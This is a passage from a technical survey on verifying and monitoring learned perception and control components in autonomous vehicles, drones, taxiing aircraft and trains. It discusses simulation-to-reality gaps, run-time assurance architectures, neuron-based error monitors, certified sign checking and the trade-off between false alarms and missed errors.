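This comparison is fairer than the car's, because the results in the first column come from testing the complete drone. The highest failure rate consistent with the evidence falls from 0.39% to 0.19%, because the proof covers just over half of the scenarios.

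The proofs for the car took significant time to write by hand. An AI coding assistant wrote the drone's proofs in a few minutes. These are no less reliable, because ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved and Lean checks every proof.

### What the bound inherits from the scenarios and the simulator

Like any error rate, the bound depends on how common each condition is. Difficult conditions make up about two thirds of the car's scenarios, so the bound may be too optimistic for a region where they are more common.

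The contract's assumptions limit the result further. The car starts from a standstill, and neither car exceeds 5.4 m/s, or about 19 km/h. ScenicProver would count a faster run as a success because it violates the speed assumption, so the 94.59% provides no evidence about motorway speeds.

The simulated sensors are also very simple. Each adds an error to the true distance, which for the camera is a small amount of random noise. No neural network processes an image in this case study, so it demonstrates how to combine evidence but not how well a real camera system performs. ScenicProver could run a real network on rendered images, but the result would then depend on how realistic those images are. Vin and colleagues state that their guarantee holds for the simulated system and leave the difference from reality to future work.

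Very low failure rates are hard to confirm even in simulation. At the drone simulation's rate of 1,752 runs in eight hours, one machine would have to run for 36 years without a failure to show with 99.9% confidence that the probability of failure is below 10⁻⁷ per run. More machines would shorten this, but Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues note that repeating simulations reduces only sampling error, not errors in the simulation model. For example, if no simulated image contains glare, millions of runs won't show how the system handles it.

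### When simulated results carry over to reality

Fremont and colleagues repeated seven of their pedestrian tests on a closed track, with a real car and a dummy. Two tests had been unsafe in simulation and five had been safe:

| Result in simulation | Runs on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 5 (62.5%) |
| Safe | 15 | 1 (6.7%) |

The simulator was useful for choosing tests, which matters because setting up the track alone took eight people half a day. But individual results differed widely between simulation and track. In one test, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in simulation and 1.94 metres in one of the track runs. The researchers attributed only one of the six unsafe runs to perception. In that run, the car failed to detect the dummy for at least a second and hit it. They attributed four others to planning and one to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's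 path.

Fremont and colleagues also measured the largest deviation between real and simulated paths, using a measure that combines errors in position and timing. If this deviation has a small enough upper limit, a guarantee about the simulation carries over to the real car. The measured values were between 5 and 11 metres or seconds, while the requirement concerns a distance of 2.5 metres. They conclude that their simulator is not accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car.

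Perception had a larger effect in an experiment with a small model car. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared real drives with a simulation of the same rooms and obstacles. They also tried mixed reality, in which the real car drives and a program inserts virtual objects into its real sensor data. One driving system finds obstacles with a laser-based depth sensor, and the other uses a neural network that steers directly from camera images. These are the numbers of failed drives:

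| System and track | Reality | Simulation | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth sensor, obstacle on a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, obstacle on a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulation missed real failures in the first and third rows and produced failures in the second row that did not occur in reality. A bound computed from the simulated drives could therefore have been far too optimistic for one system and far too pessimistic for the other. When the researchers gave the depth-sensor system the true obstacle positions, it succeeded in all eight drives in both reality and simulation, so perception had caused the failures.

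Mixed reality matched the number of failures in every row, but the samples are small. The method also needs a physical vehicle, so it cannot produce millions of runs.

### Correcting a simulation with real data

Another option is to use a few real drives to correct many simulated ones. *Sim2Val* (2025) does this with control variates, a standard statistical technique. Each recorded drive has a simulated counterpart, and the simulator also produces additional runs. The estimate of a real average is then

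real average ≈ R + β · (S_all − S_paired)

Here R is the average of the recorded drives, S_paired is the average of their simulated counterparts, S_all is the average of a larger set of simulated runs, and β is a weight. If the simulator always overstates a distance by 2 metres, both simulated averages are 2 metres too high and the error cancels. For the closest distance to other objects at intersections, 138 paired drives gave as precise an estimate as 807 real drives alone. The gain depends on how closely simulated and real results agree. The experiment estimated an average distance, not the probability of a rare collision.

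Analysts can also limit the modelling error for a vehicle's motion. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) computes a limit γ(x, u) on the difference between a deterministic model's next state and the average next state of a model with random disturbances, for every state x and command u. The limit holds with a stated confidence, so a controller designer could use it as an allowance for modelling error. This works for a few physical quantities such as position and speed. For camera images, analysts would need a limit on how differently the network responds to real and simulated images of the same scene, which again requires real images from the system's operating conditions.

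According to Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, guidelines from the UN's vehicle regulation body recommend comparing virtual and physical tests and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. The safety rating programme Euro NCAP requires physical verification, but its procedure for virtual tests permits idealised perception. The simulation can therefore bypass a learned classifier, so passing such a test provides little evidence about the classifier.

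## Run-time monitors as components of the model

Tests and simulations run before a system enters service and cover only the situations engineers included. A run-time monitor checks the learned component during operation and triggers a safe response if something looks wrong. The usual design, known as run-time assurance or the Simplex architecture, adds a monitor, a simpler fallback such as a braking controller, and a switch that passes on commands from either the learned component or the fallback.

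The system proof then needs no contract for the learned component, which may output anything. It rests on the three added components, and it needs three conditions:

1. The monitor detects every error that could lead to a violation.
2. It does so early enough for the fallback to take over.
3. The fallback keeps the system safe from every state in which it may take over.

### How early the switch must act

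*SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for robots, states such conditions precisely. In one example, a drone's off-the-shelf controller usually flies well but overshoots at high speed and hits obstacles. A decision module, which combines the monitor and the switch, runs every Δ seconds. It switches to the fallback if any possible sequence of commands could take the drone out of a defined safe set within 2Δ seconds. The fallback must keep the drone inside that set from every state in it. If the drone also starts with enough margin, it never leaves the safe set. The only fact about the untrusted controller that the proof uses is the range of commands it can give.

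The braking aircraft from the earlier example shows why the module looks two periods ahead. At its top speed of 10 m/s, the aircraft needs 25 metres to stop. If Δ is 0.5 seconds, it covers at most 10 metres in two periods, so the module must switch if less than 35 metres remain at a check. In the worst case, exactly 35 metres remain at one check and the module does not switch. It switches at the next check, at 30 metres, but the fallback may not start braking until 25 metres, which is just enough. With a look-ahead of one period, braking could start at 20 metres, which is too late.

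A switching rule that considers every possible command is conservative. The decision module in *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) considers only the states that the current controllers can reach. It checks that these states are safe and that the system can still recover at the end of the period. This should cause fewer unnecessary switches, but it requires predicting what the current controllers will do, which is difficult when one of them is a neural network.

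*SOTER* also assumes that the estimated state is accurate within known bounds. Learned perception breaks this assumption. If the classifier that supplies the distance to the obstacle has missed the obstacle, the decision module's input shows a clear taxiway and the module never switches. A monitor for perception therefore needs another source of information.

### Monitors for a taxiing aircraft

Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes an early design of this kind from the aerospace company Collins, developed in DARPA's Assured Autonomy project. A neural network estimates the position of the centre line from camera images. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the line by conventional means:

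- The GPS monitor adds up measured velocities.
- The computer vision monitor looks for the line with edge and pattern detection.
- The inertial monitor adds up measured accelerations and serves as a reserve if the other two are unavailable.

A fourth monitor checks whether the camera image resembles the network's training data, which helps determine when an intervention can end. A selector picks the position estimate with the highest confidence, and a contingency manager then commands normal speed, slow speed or a halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, so the aircraft makes fewer unnecessary stops on the runway.

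Cofer explains that the engineers modelled this architecture in AADL and verified its contracts with AGREE. They generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, together with proofs of correctness. AGREE assumes that the monitors meet their contracts, so conventional verification of the monitors' algorithms has to provide the evidence that they are accurate.

The team tested the design with deliberately poor networks. One was trained only on morning images and had to steer at 4 p.m., and another was trained only on afternoon images and had to steer at noon. The monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These demonstrations show that the mechanism works, but Cofer gives no failure rates.

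The monitors are also not fully independent. The vision monitor's estimate resets the GPS position, and the better of those two estimates initialises the inertial monitor, so one wrong vision estimate could spread to all three. Low sun or worn markings might cause errors in the vision monitor and the network at the same time.

Cofer asks whether engineers can define monitors and fallbacks that are easier to verify than the learned component. For taxiing, they probably can, because the monitor only has to recognise that the aircraft is getting close to the edge. Defining such a monitor for obstacle detection is harder, because neither GPS nor an inertial sensor can detect an object such as a suitcase.

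### From taxiing to collision avoidance

A later phase of the same DARPA project applied the design to aircraft that must avoid each other. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a system in which a neural network and a conventional backup planner each propose an avoidance route. The run-time assurance software predicts where each route would take the aircraft and where the other aircraft will go, then selects a route. The demonstrations included a moving storm cell and an intentionally defective network.

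The team also analysed a collision avoidance network with the verifier Marabou. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. A route selector can tolerate such a defect if its predictions are accurate and the backup route is safe. Both conditions are easier to meet here than with a camera, because the other aircraft broadcasts its position. Cofer expects complex vision functions to remain a challenge where aviation demands the highest assurance.

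In some designs a person does the switching and may fail to do it. Ganeriwala and colleagues added this failure to their AADL model as a silent pilot, who does not act when the assistant detects the unreliable sensor and issues a warning. Their scenario also assumes that the fallback sensors, the laser scanner and the inertial sensor, are more reliable than GPS.

### Rules mined from TaxiNet's neurons

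In their 2023 case study, Păsăreanu and colleagues gave TaxiNet a monitor that checks for patterns inside the network that tend to accompany errors, and needs no second sensor. To find these patterns, they recorded the values of 160 neurons in three late layers for 5,554 images. They then trained decision trees to separate images with errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees from the rest.

Each path through a tree gives a rule. One rule consists of eight inequalities, such as "neuron 85 in the first of these layers is at most −0.998". It applied to 755 images, and the network made a large error on every one. The rules describe patterns in data, so the network may still give a correct answer for an image that matches one.

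The team then selected the rules that covered many images and applied them to the usual 11,108 test images. An image fails the check if it matches any selected rule. In total, 9,125 images (82.1%) passed.

| | All images | Images that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Heading classified correctly | 70.0% | 76.0% |
| Position classified correctly | 62.4% | 65.8% |
| Right heading mistaken for left | 10.7% | 4.8% |
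| Straight heading mistaken for left | 30.4% | 25.0% |

According to the published counts, the network misclassified the heading in 3,333 images, and the check removed 1,143 of them (34%). It also removed 840 of the 7,775 images with a correctly classified heading (11%), although some of those 840 may have had a large position error. About two thirds of the heading errors still reach the controller, so the check can lower the estimated risk but cannot support a proof of safety.

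### The check inside the Markov chain

To calculate the effect on the whole system, Păsăreanu and colleagues added the check to the TaxiNet Markov chain as the first step of each cycle. With probability 0.821 the image passes, and the cycle continues with the network's estimate. With probability 0.179 it fails, a counter goes up by one, and the camera takes another image. After ten failures in a row, the system aborts the taxi run. The probabilities of the network's estimates now come only from images that passed.

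The team found that the check reduced the probabilities of leaving the taxiway and of exceeding the heading limit. Working through the model with the published tables gives these figures for the heading limit:

| Cycles | Without the check | With the check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98% | 0.43% |
| 3 | 1.7% | 0.76% |
| 4 | 2.9% | 1.3% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 1.8% |

The risk falls by more than half even though heading accuracy rises by only six percentage points. This is mainly because the check removes many of the images in which the network mistakes a right heading for a left one, the error behind the most likely route to a violation.

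The probability of an abort, which requires ten failures in a row, is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per cycle. The paper gives a higher probability, on the order of 10⁻⁶, for a run of four cycles.

### Ten readings of the same scene

The abort figure depends on treating the ten readings as independent. In reality, the second image shows almost the same scene as the first, in the same light. If glare made the first image fail, it will probably make the next one fail too. The overall failure rate of 17.9% is compatible with very different abort probabilities:

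| Chance that the check fails again after a failure | Probability of aborting in one cycle |
|---|---|
| 17.9% (independent) | 0.000003% |
| 90% | 6.9% |
| 100% | 17.9% |

In the last case, about 63% of five-cycle runs would end in an abort if the cycles were independent. A monitor that seems to cause almost no interruptions in the model could therefore be unusable on an aircraft.

Dependence between readings can also affect the error probabilities. An image that passes after several failures comes from a difficult scene, so the network may be less accurate on it than on a typical image that passes.

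The model also keeps the aircraft still while the camera repeats its reading. At ten images per second, ten readings take one second, and in that time an aircraft taxiing at 25 knots covers about 13 metres without a new estimate. A model used to check whether the monitor acts in time would have to include this movement.

The model uses the same pass rate for every state, but in the test data the check rejected 21% of images with a straight heading, 19% with a right heading and only 5% with a left heading. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that a separate pass rate for each state would be more precise.

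### Certified control: evidence for a train sign

In certified control, the learned component must supply a certificate, which is evidence for its answer, and a small conventional program checks that certificate. Only the checker needs formal verification. Roßbach and Leuschel developed the checker that the KI-LOK project later used in its train simulations (*Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, 2023).

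The certificate contains the camera image, the detected class and a box around the sign. The three signs in the study each show two semicircles and differ only in their angle. An angle of 0 degrees means stop, while 45 and 90 degrees allow the train to pass. The checker crops the image to the box and looks for two separate outlines of similar size and orientation, within 18 degrees of the expected angle. If the detector mistakes a stop sign for a 45-degree sign, the outlines have the wrong angle and the checker rejects the answer.

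They tested three sizes of a YOLOv8 detector on 28,283 artificial images, made by pasting distorted pictures of signs onto views from train cabs:

| Detector | False detections, without and with the checker | Share of signs found, without and with the checker |
|---|---|---|
| Nano | 4,597 → 2 | 58% → 50% |
| Small | 3,545 → 3 | 61% → 52% |
| Medium | 5,944 → 0 | 52% → 47% |

The checker removes nearly all false detections and takes only 0.7 milliseconds per sign. But it cannot catch a missed sign, because without a detection there is no certificate to check. It also adds misses by rejecting correct detections, which is dangerous if the sign means stop. Roßbach and Leuschel leave unrecognised signs to other measures, such as systematic testing. They had also not yet verified the checker.

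A designer could instead require a certificate that the track ahead is clear and have the train stop whenever the certificate is missing. However, a simple program can confirm the presence of two semicircles much more easily than the absence of every possible obstacle.

The artificial images may also have been too easy for the checker. They came from a small number of original sign pictures, and the checker rejected 10% to 15% of the correct detections. In the later simulations with real video images, Gruteser and colleagues counted 9,155 correct detections over 500 runs with the signal map alone, but 2,094 when they added the checker. The runs with the checker were about an eighth shorter, which explains only a small part of the difference.

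### Correcting the estimate instead of switching

The reversed perception contract, published by Miao and colleagues in September 2026, uses a correction component between perception and the controller and needs no fallback controller. The component replaces each estimate with the most dangerous true state consistent with it.

Their theorem guarantees safety if the controller is safe with perfect perception, the computed set always contains the true state, and any command that is safe in the most dangerous state in the set is also safe in the others. The last condition is plausible when distance is the only quantity, since braking for a car 20 metres ahead is also safe if the car is 35 metres ahead. With several quantities, the method needs a formula that ranks combinations of distance, lane position and heading by danger, and the team chose the formula's weights by trial.

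They tested the method in CARLA, combining three controllers, three road shapes and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real networks, only the nine clear-weather scenarios were safe. The 33 successful corrections among the other 45 were spread very unevenly across the controllers:

| Steering method | Unsafe scenarios | Made safe by the correction |
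|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Simplified kinematic | 15 | 15 |

The perception networks, the correction and the weather were the same for all three controllers, so a success rate measured with one does not hold for another. This may be because the controllers steer the car into different states, some of which the correction handles badly.

The correction is itself a learned component. A Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of answers instead of a single one, learned the sets from 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. On new data, its set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. If the errors were independent, a run with 50 estimates would have a 99% chance of at least one error, so the theorem's condition would almost never hold for a whole run. The evidence for the method is therefore the 33 successful simulations rather than the proof.

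The cost in time was small. Even the nine scenarios that were already safe took only 1.0% to 4.6% longer than with perfect perception.

### When false alarms outweigh missed errors

A stricter monitor catches more errors but also intervenes more often when nothing is wrong. Each intervention carries its own risk, since a halt on an active runway may cause a collision. A simple estimate of the accident rate includes both effects:

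accident rate = e · (1 − d) + (e · d + a) · r

Here e is the rate of dangerous errors, d the share that the monitor detects in time, a the rate of false alarms, and r the probability that an intervention leads to an accident. The formula assumes that every undetected dangerous error does so. In an invented example, e is one per 1,000 hours and r is one in 10,000:

| Monitor | Errors detected in time | False alarms per hour | Accidents per hour |
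|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 1 × 10⁻³ |
| Moderate | 99% | 0.1 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Strict | 99.9% | 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |

The strict monitor misses a tenth as many errors as the moderate one, but it stops the aircraft so often that the system becomes five times as dangerous. Comparing the monitors only by missed errors would therefore lead to choosing the more dangerous one.

A milder response to most alarms reduces this problem. One option is to slow down before halting. Zheng and colleagues propose another, a "shield" that first restricts or modifies individual commands that would break a safety constraint. The verified fallback takes over only if the shield is not enough or if the assumptions behind the learned controller no longer hold. In the example above, if nine out of ten alarms only required the aircraft to slow down, and slowing down carried no risk, both monitors would lead to about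 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ accidents per hour.
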